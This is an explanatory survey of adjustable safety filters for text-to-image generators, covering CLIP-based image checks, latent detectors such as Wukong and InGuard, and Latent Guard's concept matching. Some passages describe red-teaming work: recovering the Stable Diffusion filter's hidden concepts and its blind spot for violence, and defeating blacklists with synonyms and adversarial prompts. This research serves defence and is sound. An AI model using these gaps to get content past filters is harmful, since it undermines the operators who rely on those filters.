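# Adjustable safety filters for text-to-image models that need no retraining

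## Where a filter sits in image generation and what can be adjusted

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Any company that offers such a model to the public has to refuse or alter some requests, and the software that does so is a safety filter. A deployment's policy is the set of rules for which images the service may produce. An adjustable filter lets the operator change that policy while the service runs, by editing a list of concepts, a numerical threshold, a written rule or a collection of examples. This does not change the weights (the learned numbers) of any model involved.

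Operators need adjustable filters because the same picture can be fine in one product and unacceptable in another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a catalogue of image policies for testing filters. Its policy for medical teaching permits a drawing of genitals from an anatomy textbook. Its strict family-safe policy, the sort a children's product would use, blocks the same drawing, even for teaching. A picture of a cannabis leaf is allowed under the policy for places where the drug is legal, such as Canada or Thailand, but blocked under the policy for all-ages social platforms.

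A single strictness setting could not switch a filter between some of the policies in the catalogue, because neither policy is stricter than the other. For example, the policy for news archives allows real graphic violence in a historical record but blocks fictional graphic violence. The policy for gaming platforms allows fictional gore but blocks real bloodshed that has no fictional framing.

### From prompt to picture

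In many current systems, a language model rewrites a user's request, such as "an anatomical drawing of a woman's chest for a nursing course", into a longer and more detailed prompt before passing it to the image model. The Microsoft Lens Team's *Lens* (2026), which presents a mid-sized image model, calls this language model the reasoner and treats such rewriting as standard practice. A filter that checks only what the user typed therefore does not check the text that the image model receives.

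The prompt then goes to the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text, a word or an image. Stable Diffusion models use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Newer generators often use a general language model instead. For example, *Z-Image* (2025) uses Qwen3-4B, and Lens uses the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The strengths and weaknesses of a filter built on embeddings therefore depend on which encoder the generator uses.

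*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides models like Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a network that generates a latent, and a decoder. The latent is a compressed form of the image. In Stable Diffusion, it has one eighth of the picture's height and width, and four channels instead of three colours, according to *LGTM* (2026), a paper on controlling light in generated images. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, and its latent has 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Generation starts from a latent of random noise. At each denoising step, the network takes the current latent and the prompt's embeddings, and moves the latent slightly from noise towards an image that fits the prompt. *LatentStore* (2026), a paper on storing generated images, puts the usual number of steps at 20 to 50. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels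 in a single pass, using a tiny fraction of the computation that denoising takes.

Some generators do not use denoising steps. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive image generator built into the GPT-4o language model. It produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. Filters that work on denoising steps need changes to work with such a system, while filters on the prompt or the finished image do not.

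### Four places to check

A filter can act on the prompt's words, on the prompt's embeddings, on the half-formed latent or on the finished image.

Checking the prompt takes little compute and requires no access to the generator's internals, but a prompt is an imperfect predictor of the image it will produce. Alibaba AAIG's *InGuard* (2026) ran 10,000 prompts through five image models and had a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) label the results. Between 21.6% and 94% of the images from risky prompts were labeled risky, depending on the model and the kind of risk. For harmless prompts, the share was no higher than 3.2% in any group. A filter that blocks every risky prompt will therefore also block many that would have produced acceptable images.

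A filter on the embeddings reuses vectors that the text encoder has to compute anyway. It also lets the system change the embedding instead of refusing, and generate the image without the unwanted content, as SAFREE does. This is called steering, and a filter can also steer the denoising.

Once denoising has begun, a filter can examine a rough version of the picture. In an example from Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image, the InGuard team estimated the final latent from the latent at an early step and decoded the estimate. The scene was recognisable by steps 2 to 3 of a run numbered 0 to 8. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) read the generator's internal activity at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and decide once, after step 15, whether to stop generation. For the requests they intercepted, skipping the remaining 35 steps cut generation time by more than 60%.

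The finished image is the best evidence for a filter because it is exactly what the user would receive, but by then the service has done all the computation. How much computation an earlier check could save depends on the generator. Lens takes 3.15 seconds on one high-end graphics processor to make a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in 20 steps, and its four-step version takes 0.84 seconds. Stopping the four-step version early saves very little, and the savings from checking the latent shrink as generators get faster.

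The InGuard paper calls checks on the prompt text and the finished image outer guardrails, and checks on embeddings and latents inner guardrails. Only someone with access to the generator's internals can install inner guardrails. The blocking layers described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a September 2026 service, are all outer guardrails: a check before the request reaches the image model, a monitor on the input text and images, and the same monitor on the output image.

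### Similarity and thresholds

Many adjustable filters check for the concepts on an editable concept list. A concept is a kind of content named by a word or short phrase, such as "murder" or an artist's name. To check whether a prompt involves a concept, the filter can embed both and compare the vectors. Since a prompt yields one vector per token, many methods first average these into a single vector.

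The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If the concept "nudity" has the embedding (4, 3) and the nursing-course prompt has (3, 4), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If "a bowl of fruit" has the embedding (−3, 4), the products add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so its similarity to the concept is 0. Vector length doesn't affect the similarity, so a prompt at (8, 6), which points the same way as the concept, scores 1.

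The threshold is the score at which the filter acts. At 0.8 this filter blocks the nursing drawing and passes the fruit. Raising a threshold on similarity makes a filter more lenient. Some papers instead use cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, so raising the threshold makes the filter stricter. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), for example, blocks a prompt when its distance to any listed concept falls below the threshold.

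One similarity score and one threshold are not enough to express a rule such as "nudity, except in teaching". The score measures similarity to a concept, and a drawing for teaching nurses is similar to "nudity". An operator can permit the drawing by removing "nudity" from the list or raising the threshold, but either change also lets through pictures unrelated to nursing.

### Measuring a filter

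Recall is the share of violating items that a filter catches. A filter that blocks everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted items that the filter wrongly flags. Lowering a similarity threshold never reduces either rate, so careful comparisons hold one fixed. Li and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts (5%), and then compared recall.

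Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common violations are among the items tested. For example, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95% on a test set where half the items violate the policy, but only about 16% on traffic where one request in a hundred does.

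| | Test set: 100 violating, 100 permitted | Traffic: 100 violating, 9,900 permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Violating items caught | 95 | 95 |
| Permitted items flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Both columns describe the same filter. Test sets with equal halves are common in this field (Li and colleagues match each collection of unsafe prompts with as many harmless ones), so a filter can have a high F1 on such a set even if most of its refusals in service are mistakes. Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter sorts correctly, can also mislead, because a filter that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate in the traffic column.

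AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, measures a filter's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random violating item scores higher than a random permitted one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two violating prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two permitted ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the violating prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. A high AUC means that a good threshold exists, but the operator still has to find it, and the right value for one concept or generator may be wrong for another.

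### Trained classifiers and word lists

The established alternative to an adjustable filter is a fine-tuned safety classifier. Its developers label examples by hand as safe or unsafe (or by category) and adjust the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the written policy as input. It infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires retraining. OpenAI also credits these classifiers with high performance at low cost and low delay, which explains why they remain in use.

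The operator of a trained classifier can change the threshold for each category or ignore that category's output, but cannot add a category, or split one in a way the training labels don't, without retraining. InGuard's detector for latents, for example, has outputs for pornography and gore, and another that distinguishes five protected cartoon characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob, from everything else. A sixth character counts as "other" until somebody gathers examples and retrains the detector. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new US president, whose name a service may want to block the day after an election.

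A word blacklist searches the prompt for forbidden words. It needs no training, and a new entry takes effect with the next request. But it matches spelling rather than meaning. Liu and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of harmless prompts and prompts that a language model had written around listed concepts. With a list of 578 concepts, the blacklist classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. When the researchers replaced the concepts with synonyms, accuracy fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance. With a separate list of 145 concepts, the same change reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 48.2%. Since half the prompts were harmless, accuracy below 50% means the blacklist flagged harmless prompts slightly more often than violating ones.

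Word lists also block harmless prompts. The Intercept (2023) reported that Midjourney, a commercial image service, refused prompts with "cervix", "condom" and "speculum" but accepted "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope". A list like that rules out much of gynaecology teaching, and it has no threshold to loosen. Most of the filters in later sections are meant to be as easy to edit as a blacklist but to match meaning instead of spelling.

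### Three meanings of "without retraining"

Papers on these filters often advertise that they work "without retraining", and the phrase covers three situations that cost the operator different things.

Some methods require no safety training. The filter compares or modifies embeddings from an existing model built for another purpose. SAFREE, for example, modifies the prompt's embedding. Adding a concept to the filter takes little more computation than a pass through the text encoder, but the quality of the embeddings limits how well the filter can work.

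Other methods train a component once and reconfigure it afterwards. Latent Guard trains a small layer on top of the text encoder, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. After that, the operator only edits the concept list. Liu and colleagues describe the framework as "requiring no finetuning", but this is true only of the image generator, since the filter's own layer has to be trained. That layer works with the encoder it was trained on, so switching to a generator with a different encoder may require retraining it.

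The remaining methods use a model trained to read policies. PolicyShiftGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard take the policy as an input alongside the content they judge, so the operator can change the policy by rewriting its text. Their developers trained them extensively, but on the general skill of applying a written rule. Later sections state which of the three meanings applies to each method.

Some recent lightweight filters fit none of them. Li and colleagues leave the image generator untouched and train only a simple linear detector, using 144 examples of the concept to be blocked and 256 harmless ones. An operator can adjust the detector's threshold freely, but each new concept or generator requires training a new detector, even if that training is short.

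## Scoring the image, finished or half-formed

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with a filter that checks the finished image. Its code was public, but the developers had not documented how the filter worked or what it looked for. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed both in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter is old and has obvious gaps, but it is a good place to start because its whole policy is a short list of vectors and numbers.

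### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder. Because it learned to match images with captions, the embedding of a picture of a naked person should lie close to the embedding of the word "nude". The filter runs each finished image through the image encoder, which returns a vector of 768 numbers, and compares that vector with 17 stored text embeddings. Each stored concept has its own threshold. If **x** is the image's embedding, **c**ᵢ the embedding of concept i and tᵢ its threshold, the filter blacks out the image when, for at least one concept,

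cos(**x**, **c**ᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

The adjustment a is normally 0. The filter also stores three "special care" concepts with thresholds of their own. If the image exceeds any of these, a becomes 0.01, which in effect lowers all 17 of the main thresholds by 0.01. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two values of a the wrong way round, but its main text has the rule right.)

Suppose a photograph of a family on a beach has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", whose threshold is 0.19. The score is −0.005, so the photograph passes. If it also exceeds the threshold for "young child", one of the special care concepts, the filter adds 0.01, which raises the score to 0.005, and blocks the photograph. All 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so an adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of their range. They are this low because CLIP gives even a well-matched picture and text only a modest similarity.

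Editing this policy requires no training. Hugging Face, a distributor of open models, maintains a version of the *safety checker* that stores the concept vectors as fixed numbers, which training would not update. An operator can delete a vector, change its threshold, or pass a new word through CLIP's text encoder and store the result. The code reserves room for exactly 17 concepts, so a longer list also requires changing that number. Raising a makes the filter stricter on every concept at once, and a comment in Hugging Face's code warns that this will also block more benign images. The engineer Vicki Boykis (2022) remarked on how manual all this was, with human judgement setting the thresholds. An operator who adds a concept can compute its vector in a moment, but must also choose a threshold, and finding a good one requires a set of test images.

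The developers published the vectors without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly by embedding long lists of words and looking for matches. They later confirmed the result with a list they found in a repository of LAION, an organisation that assembles training data. All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts described children. No concept covered violence or gore, and the filter let both through in the researchers' tests. The special care rule did not help, because it only tightens the thresholds for the sexual concepts.

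A developer who installed the filter could have closed part of this gap by adding a few words such as "gore", but only after learning that the gap existed, which nobody can tell from a list of vectors. This is partly why Rando and colleagues argue for open documentation, which would let developers adapt the filter to their own products.

The filter also blocked pictures that broke no rule. Rando and colleagues generated 15 images from a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of them. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Fifteen images are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the swimsuit is unlikely to explain the difference between the names. Every blocked image exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some also exceeded those for "uncensored"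 and "18+". CLIP evidently associates these vague labels with more than nudity. An operator could remove "nsfw" from the list and keep "nude" and "naked", but the filter might then miss images that only "nsfw" catches.

Another weakness of whole-image scores is that one embedding has to represent everything in the picture, so the more unrelated detail the picture contains, the less a sensitive part affects the score.

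Later models did not always include the filter. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the standard software for SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, lacks it. The reply also explains how to attach the old code. This works because the filter needs only the finished picture, whatever model produced it.

### Comparing the image with an acceptable concept

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, keep the CLIP comparison but give the image two phrases to match instead of one. The first names the unacceptable concept, such as "violence", and the second an acceptable counterpart, such as "peaceful". If s_u and s_a are the image's cosine similarities to the two phrases, Espresso computes

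p = exp(s_u / 0.01) / (exp(s_u / 0.01) + exp(s_a / 0.01))

and blocks the image if p is above one half, which happens exactly when s_u is larger than s_a. Dividing by 0.01 turns small gaps into confident answers. When s_u exceeds s_a by 0.01, p is 0.73, and when the gap is 0.05, p is 0.99. An operator who wants a more lenient filter can require a higher p, and Das and colleagues use such a threshold in their mathematical analysis of the filter.

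This rule does not depend on how high CLIP's similarities are in general, so anything that lowers a picture's similarity to both phrases equally leaves the decision unchanged. But the rule has to assign every picture to one of the two phrases, even a picture of a bus that is unrelated to both.

The acceptable phrase is part of the policy, and its wording matters. For nudity, Das and colleagues first considered "clothed", but the filter then blocked acceptable pictures with a little bare skin, so they chose "clean". For a character or a person, they used a broader category: "robot" for R2D2, "cat" for Grumpy Cat, and "woman" for Taylor Swift.

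They also fine-tuned CLIP for each concept, using 10 unacceptable and 10 acceptable prompts with one image each. This took about nine minutes on one graphics card. For characters and people, the training pushes the text embeddings of the two sets of prompts apart. For opposites such as "violence" and "peaceful", separating the text embeddings alone could break the link between texts and their images, so the training also pulls each image towards its own prompt and away from prompts of the other kind.

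For comparison, Das and colleagues trained a classifier from an earlier paper, *Unsafe Diffusion*. The classifier puts a small network on top of CLIP and learns from 776 labelled images. Espresso caught far more unwanted images on all four concepts, but raised somewhat more false alarms on two.

| Concept | Recall, trained classifier | Recall, Espresso | False positive rate, trained classifier | False positive rate, Espresso |
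|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 61% | 86% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8% |
| Disturbing | 11% | 47% | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful | 0% | 58% | 1% | 6% |

I would be careful with these recall figures.

Das and colleagues appear to have labelled the unacceptable images by their prompts, which came from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, labelled the images directly and found that only 32% of those SDXL made from I2P prompts were unsafe. Das and colleagues used an older generator and selected their nudity prompts more strictly, so the share in their test may differ. But if many of their "violent" images contained no violence, the classifier was right to accept some of the images it was counted as missing, and some of Espresso's detections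 were false alarms.

The false positive rates come from 200 everyday captions, so they don't show how Espresso handles borderline pictures, such as a boxing match. Das and colleagues leave that test to future work. They did test prompts that attack software wrote to evade filters. Across five attacks and four concepts, Espresso missed between 0% and 70% of the resulting images, and the trained classifier missed between 0% and 100%. Espresso never missed more than the classifier in the same test.

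Das and colleagues found that the filter replaced many harmless pictures when the blocked concept had an ambiguous name. Nemo is both a cartoon fish and Jules Verne's submarine captain, and there are male and female Captain Marvels. They measured how well the delivered pictures still fitted harmless prompts, on a scale where 1 means as well as without a filter. The score was 0.98 when the blocked concept was "Taylor Swift", but only 0.37 when it was "Nemo" or "Captain Marvel". Changing the concept to "Nemo fish" raised the score to 0.97 on a smaller set of prompts, and "Captain Marvel female superhero" reached 0.90. With these more specific names, the filter still removed the intended characters.

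An operator who accepts some loss of accuracy can add a new category without training, because the comparison rule works with any two phrases and an unmodified CLIP. Fine-tuning helped most with nudity, where it widened the average gap between the two similarities by 64% on images from an attack. The gap grew by only about 2% for the four celebrities tested, but fine-tuning still had some benefit there, cutting a measure of how often the delivered picture matched "Angelina Jolie" from 0.12 to 0.03. Das and colleagues suggest that Espresso could check a list of several pairs at once, but they tested one concept at a time.

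### Reading the latent at an early step

Both filters check only the finished image. Wukong, the detector that Liu, Zhang and Long built, classifies the image at step 10 of a run that is typically 50 steps long. They chose an early step after an experiment with two prompts. They used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step, then switched to one about a dog on grass, and the finished image still contained blood. The broad content of a picture settles very early, while the latent still looks like noise to a person.

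Wukong reuses the generator's cross-attention layers, which match regions of the picture to words of the prompt. For each of seven categories (illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking content), it embeds a single word with the generator's text encoder. The cross-attention weights then score how strongly each region of the half-formed picture matches that word. Wukong uses these scores to collect a vector of features for each category, and newly trained layers turn each vector into a probability. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, which Liu, Zhang and Long set at 0.5, generation stops.

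Wukong was trained and tested on 76,400 SDXL images, ten from each of 7,640 prompts, labeled by a vision-language model. About 54% of the images were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten. Many prompts therefore produced both safe and unsafe images depending only on the random starting noise, and no filter that reads just the prompt can tell those images apart. On the test portion of this collection, Wukong had an AUC of 0.955, against 0.783 for the best of seven text filters. On two other collections, it scored 0.877 and 0.936, against 0.818 and 0.838 for the best text filter.

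Judging by the measured times of its parts, Wukong reaches a decision in about 1.9 seconds, whereas a filter on the finished image has to wait more than 10. The check adds only about 0.12 seconds to a permitted request. The abstract describes Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but Liu, Zhang and Long did not run that comparison. Their results show that step 10 is much more informative than the prompt, but not how much accuracy a filter loses by scoring the image before it is finished.

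Wukong's equations would allow an operator to add an eighth category by embedding another word, because each category starts from a word and the same trained layers process every category's features. Liu, Zhang and Long do not test this, and their other experiments give little reason to expect it to work well. Removing the trained feed-forward layers after the attention step lowered the AUC on their own collection from 0.955 to 0.781. Removing the attention to the category words instead lowered it only to 0.865. Much of Wukong's accuracy comes from what it learned from labels, so a reliable new category would need labelled images and more training.

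Switching off an existing category is easier because each category has its own probability. The most probable category matched one of the image's true labels for 83% to 94% of images, depending on the collection. Moving Wukong to another generator is harder because it depends on the U-Net, the network design in older Stable Diffusion models. Liu, Zhang and Long leave newer designs to future work.

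Other detectors examine the half-formed image in different ways. *FlowGuard* (2026) makes a rough image at a few early steps with a linear decoder, which computes each pixel as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. It then smooths away the fine noise and scores the result with a classifier. Li and colleagues avoid decoding altogether. Generators commonly run each denoising step both with and without the prompt, to strengthen the prompt's influence, and their detector uses simple statistics of the internal activity from the two runs. FlowGuard's approach could suit adjustable filtering because an operator could in principle compare the rough image with a list of concepts, as the Stable Diffusion filter does with the finished one, although FlowGuard itself relies on a trained classifier.

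### InGuard's three stages

*InGuard* (September 2026) combines a check on the prompt's embeddings, an edit to those embeddings and a check on the latent.

In the first stage, the filter averages the token embeddings from the generator's text encoder and passes the result to a small trained network. The network grades each prompt from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore, and identifies any of the five protected cartoon characters. The filter stops prompts with high grades, sends moderately risky prompts and those that name a protected character to the second stage, and lets the rest continue unchanged. Because the network reuses embeddings from a large encoder, it can be small and still accurate. It graded pornography correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 90.7% for a separate text classifier with at least 17 times as many parameters.

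An operator can move the cut-offs without training, and InGuard sets them separately for each generator. With Z-Image-Turbo, the filter refuses prompts for gore only at grade 5, while with Qwen-Image-2512 it refuses them from grade 2. But the grades limit which policies a cut-off can express. On the gore scale, grade 2 includes stabbing and torture without blood, and grade 3 includes a merely dark atmosphere, so no single cut-off can refuse a bloodless stabbing and allow a gloomy landscape.

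The second stage, called SAGE, edits the embeddings of risky prompts so that the generator produces an acceptable picture. It has a list of 34 concepts in English and Chinese: 13 for pornography, 11 for gore and two for each character. The grades from the first stage determine which of these it uses. If the columns of a matrix C are the embeddings of the selected concepts, then

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto the space that those concepts span, and subtracting the projection removes that part of the vector. With a single concept at (1, 0), for example, an embedding at (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

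SAGE has to decide which words to change. It replaces each word (strictly, each token) in turn, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the new prompt's embedding lies outside the concept space. In "a corpse in a library", replacing "corpse" should leave more outside than replacing "library". SAGE divides each word's result by the average for the other words to get a ratio r, and computes a blending weight

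γ = σ((r − 1 − α) / τ)

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The new embedding is (1 − γ) times the original plus γ times a version without the listed concepts. At r = 1 + α the two halves mix equally. Lowering α makes the edit stronger, and τ controls how abruptly the weight changes. SAFREE, an earlier method of the same kind, instead changes a word either fully or not at all. The InGuard team calls r a heuristic, since replacing one word also alters the embeddings of the others.

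This step often fails. Among flagged requests that would have produced an unsafe image, SAGE made the image safe in 29.9% of cases on HunyuanImage-2.1 and 67.6% on FLUX.2-klein, its lowest and highest rates across five generators. SAFREE's rates on the same two were 21.4% and 58.2%. Re-encoding the prompt for every word also takes time, which the paper does not measure.

The third stage therefore checks every request that reaches generation. In the generators InGuard covers, time t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the clean latent), and at each step the network predicts a velocity **v**, the direction in which the latent **x** should move. Following that direction for all of the remaining time gives an estimate of the final latent:

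**x**_final ≈ **x** + (1 − t)**v**

If one entry of the latent is 0.5 at t = 0.4 and its velocity is 1, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1. The generator has already computed the velocity, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. InGuard's trained detector, an image classifier adapted to take latents, checks this estimate. Its average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of a similar classifier on finished images. When the detector stopped a request, it saved 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps.

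### How InGuard compares with filters outside the generator

The team tested the whole system with the five generators and 10,000 RevGen prompts mentioned earlier. A vision-language model wrote most of the prompts from real images, and some of the harmless ones are deliberately borderline, such as one for a round blue robot animal that resembles the protected character Doraemon. The comparison system used a text classifier before generation and an image classifier after it. The safety rate is the share of all requests that end in a refusal or a safe image. The disturbance rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks or whose image it noticeably changes.

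| Generator | Safety, no filter | Safety, outside filters | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, outside filters | Disturbance, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

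InGuard's safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% is about the same as the outside filters', but its disturbance is 57.5% to 73.5% lower. Out of 1,000 harmless requests to Z-Image-Turbo, the outside filters would disturb about 99 and InGuard about 26.

Some of that gain probably comes from the settings. The outside text classifier refused prompts at grade 3 and above for pornography and grade 2 and above for gore, while InGuard refused pornography only at grade 5 and sent milder cases to SAGE. More lenient thresholds would probably have reduced the outside filters' disturbance too, and the image classifier would still have been there to catch unsafe results. The InGuard team acknowledges that it did not match the thresholds and that the comparison cannot separate the contributions of the three stages.

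The disturbance rate also leaves out the many risky prompts that would have produced an acceptable picture. InGuard's prompt classifier flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests whose unfiltered image was safe. Most of these flags need not lead to a refusal, since SAGE can edit the prompt instead, but the disturbance rate doesn't show how often the edit spoiled an acceptable picture.

Adding a new category to InGuard takes more than editing its list of 34 concepts. An operator could add "cannabis" to the list without any training, but this would have no effect on its own, because SAGE uses a group of concepts only when the prompt classifier detects the matching category. The operator would also need labelled prompts about cannabis for that classifier, and labelled latents from each generator for the latent detector.

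Generating those latents is the slowest part, because each one requires a full run of the generator, which takes between 5 and 28 seconds on one graphics card. A set of 5,000 therefore takes roughly 7 to 39 hours, and a set of 50,000 takes 69 to 391. The smaller set may be enough. On Z-Image-Turbo, a detector trained on 5,000 examples across all the existing categories reached an average F1 of 90.2%, compared with 92.9% for one trained on 50,000.

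## Matching the prompt against an editable list of concepts

Adding a category to InGuard can require thousands of generated latents. A word blacklist is easier to extend because a user only has to type in a new word, but it misses synonyms. Liu and colleagues designed Latent Guard to keep the editable list and match prompts against it by comparing embeddings instead of spelling.

Latent Guard adds a small trained layer that picks out the relevant words in a prompt before comparing it with a concept. Comparing the text encoder's existing embeddings directly is less precise, because the embedding of a whole prompt also reflects all its other words. In "a man gets murdered", for example, only the last word relates to the concept "murder".

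### The training data

Training this layer requires prompts paired with the concepts they contain. Liu and colleagues found no such collection, so they built CoPro, which has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote nearly all of it. The researchers gave the model a few seed terms under headings such as "Hate" and "Violence" and asked for more concepts. For each concept, the model then wrote captions of at most 20 words that had to include the concept's exact wording. Finally, it rewrote each unsafe prompt as a safe one, turning "a man gets murdered" into something like "a man gets kissed".

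Training uses 578 of the concepts, and the other 145 appear only in tests. CoPro has 56,526 unsafe prompts, each in four versions: the original, a safe rewrite, a version with a synonym for the concept, and an adversarial version. Attack software creates the adversarial version by replacing the concept with a string that looks unrelated but has a similar effect on the text encoder. The layer trains on 32,528 pairs of originals and safe rewrites, and never on the synonym or adversarial versions.

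CoPro labels a prompt "unsafe" if it was written around a listed concept, even if it wouldn't break a sensible policy. One unsafe example, written for the concept "scars", describes a girl proudly showing the wounds she got falling off her bike. When Liu and colleagues generated images from the unsafe test prompts, two automatic detectors flagged only 23% of the images, compared with 47% for the prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*. They caution that the detectors may be less reliable on synthetic images. The problem seems to have persisted in the follow-up dataset, CoProV2. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports irrelevant and safe prompts in CoProV2's unsafe categories, and keeps only prompts that a separate text classifier scored above 0.7 for harm.

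The safe half of CoPro has a different bias, because the instructions to Mixtral asked for a "very positive" statement. The two halves therefore differ in tone as well as content, and a filter could do fairly well just by recognising cheerful sentences. Neutral or borderline prompts are a harder test, and CoPro has few of them by design.

### How the layer compares a prompt with a concept

The text encoder stays frozen and returns one embedding per token for both the prompt and the concept. The new layer uses cross-attention, the same kind of operation that generators use to match regions of a picture to words. It multiplies the concept's token embeddings by a learned matrix to get queries Q, and the prompt's token embeddings by two others to get keys K and values V. It then computes

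A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

**h**ₚ = AV

where d is the length of each query, 128 in the final design. The softmax turns each row of A into positive weights that add up to 1. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", the four words might get weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80. The layer adds up the value vectors in those proportions, so "murdered" dominates the result. It runs 16 such calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and merges them into the prompt's embedding. Another learned matrix produces the concept's embedding, **h**_c.

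The prompt therefore has a different embedding for each concept on the list, built mostly from the words that relate to that concept. This should help most with long prompts.

Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Each batch has 64 concepts, each with one unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is

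L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the concept and its own unsafe prompt, the sum runs over the similarities s⁻ to the other 127 prompts in the batch, and τ controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count. The loss is small only if the concept is much closer to its own unsafe prompt than to any other prompt in the batch. The other unsafe prompts train the layer to distinguish concepts such as "murder" and "gun". The safe rewrite ideally differs from the unsafe prompt only in the offending words, which trains the layer to recognize which words matter.

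Most of Latent Guard's ability to match meanings seems to come from the paired data. When Liu and colleagues left the safe rewrites out of the loss, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms of the training concepts and from 0.908 to 0.587 on adversarial text. Replacing the cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered the AUC on adversarial text only to 0.818, and barely changed it on prompts that explicitly named unseen concepts (0.947 instead of 0.944).

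### The blocking rule, with an example

At inference, the filter computes the cosine distance between each listed concept's embedding and the prompt's embedding for that concept. It blocks the prompt if

D(**h**_c, **h**ₚ) < γ for at least one concept c on the list

where γ is the threshold. Unlike the Stable Diffusion filter, which has a threshold for each concept, Latent Guard uses one for the whole list.

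Suppose the threshold is 0.40, the list has three concepts, and a user asks for "a detective kneeling beside a stabbed man in a hotel room". The distances below are invented.

| Listed concept | Distance to the prompt | Below 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| murder | 0.24 | Yes |
| gun | 0.57 | No |
| nudity | 0.93 | No |

The distance to "murder" is below the threshold, so the filter blocks the request. If the service makes covers for crime novels, its operator might delete "murder" from the list. The smallest remaining distance is then 0.57, so the same prompt passes. The other two distances do not change, because the filter computes each one separately.

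If the list had also included "stabbing", at a distance of 0.19, deleting "murder" would not have changed the result. Because the filter matches meanings, an operator who wants to permit something has to find and delete every entry close to it, which could be tedious on a list of several hundred. The filter can help by reporting which entry was nearest. In a test on the training concepts, the nearest entry was the one the prompt had been written for in 93.1% of cases.

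### Results against a blacklist and a language model

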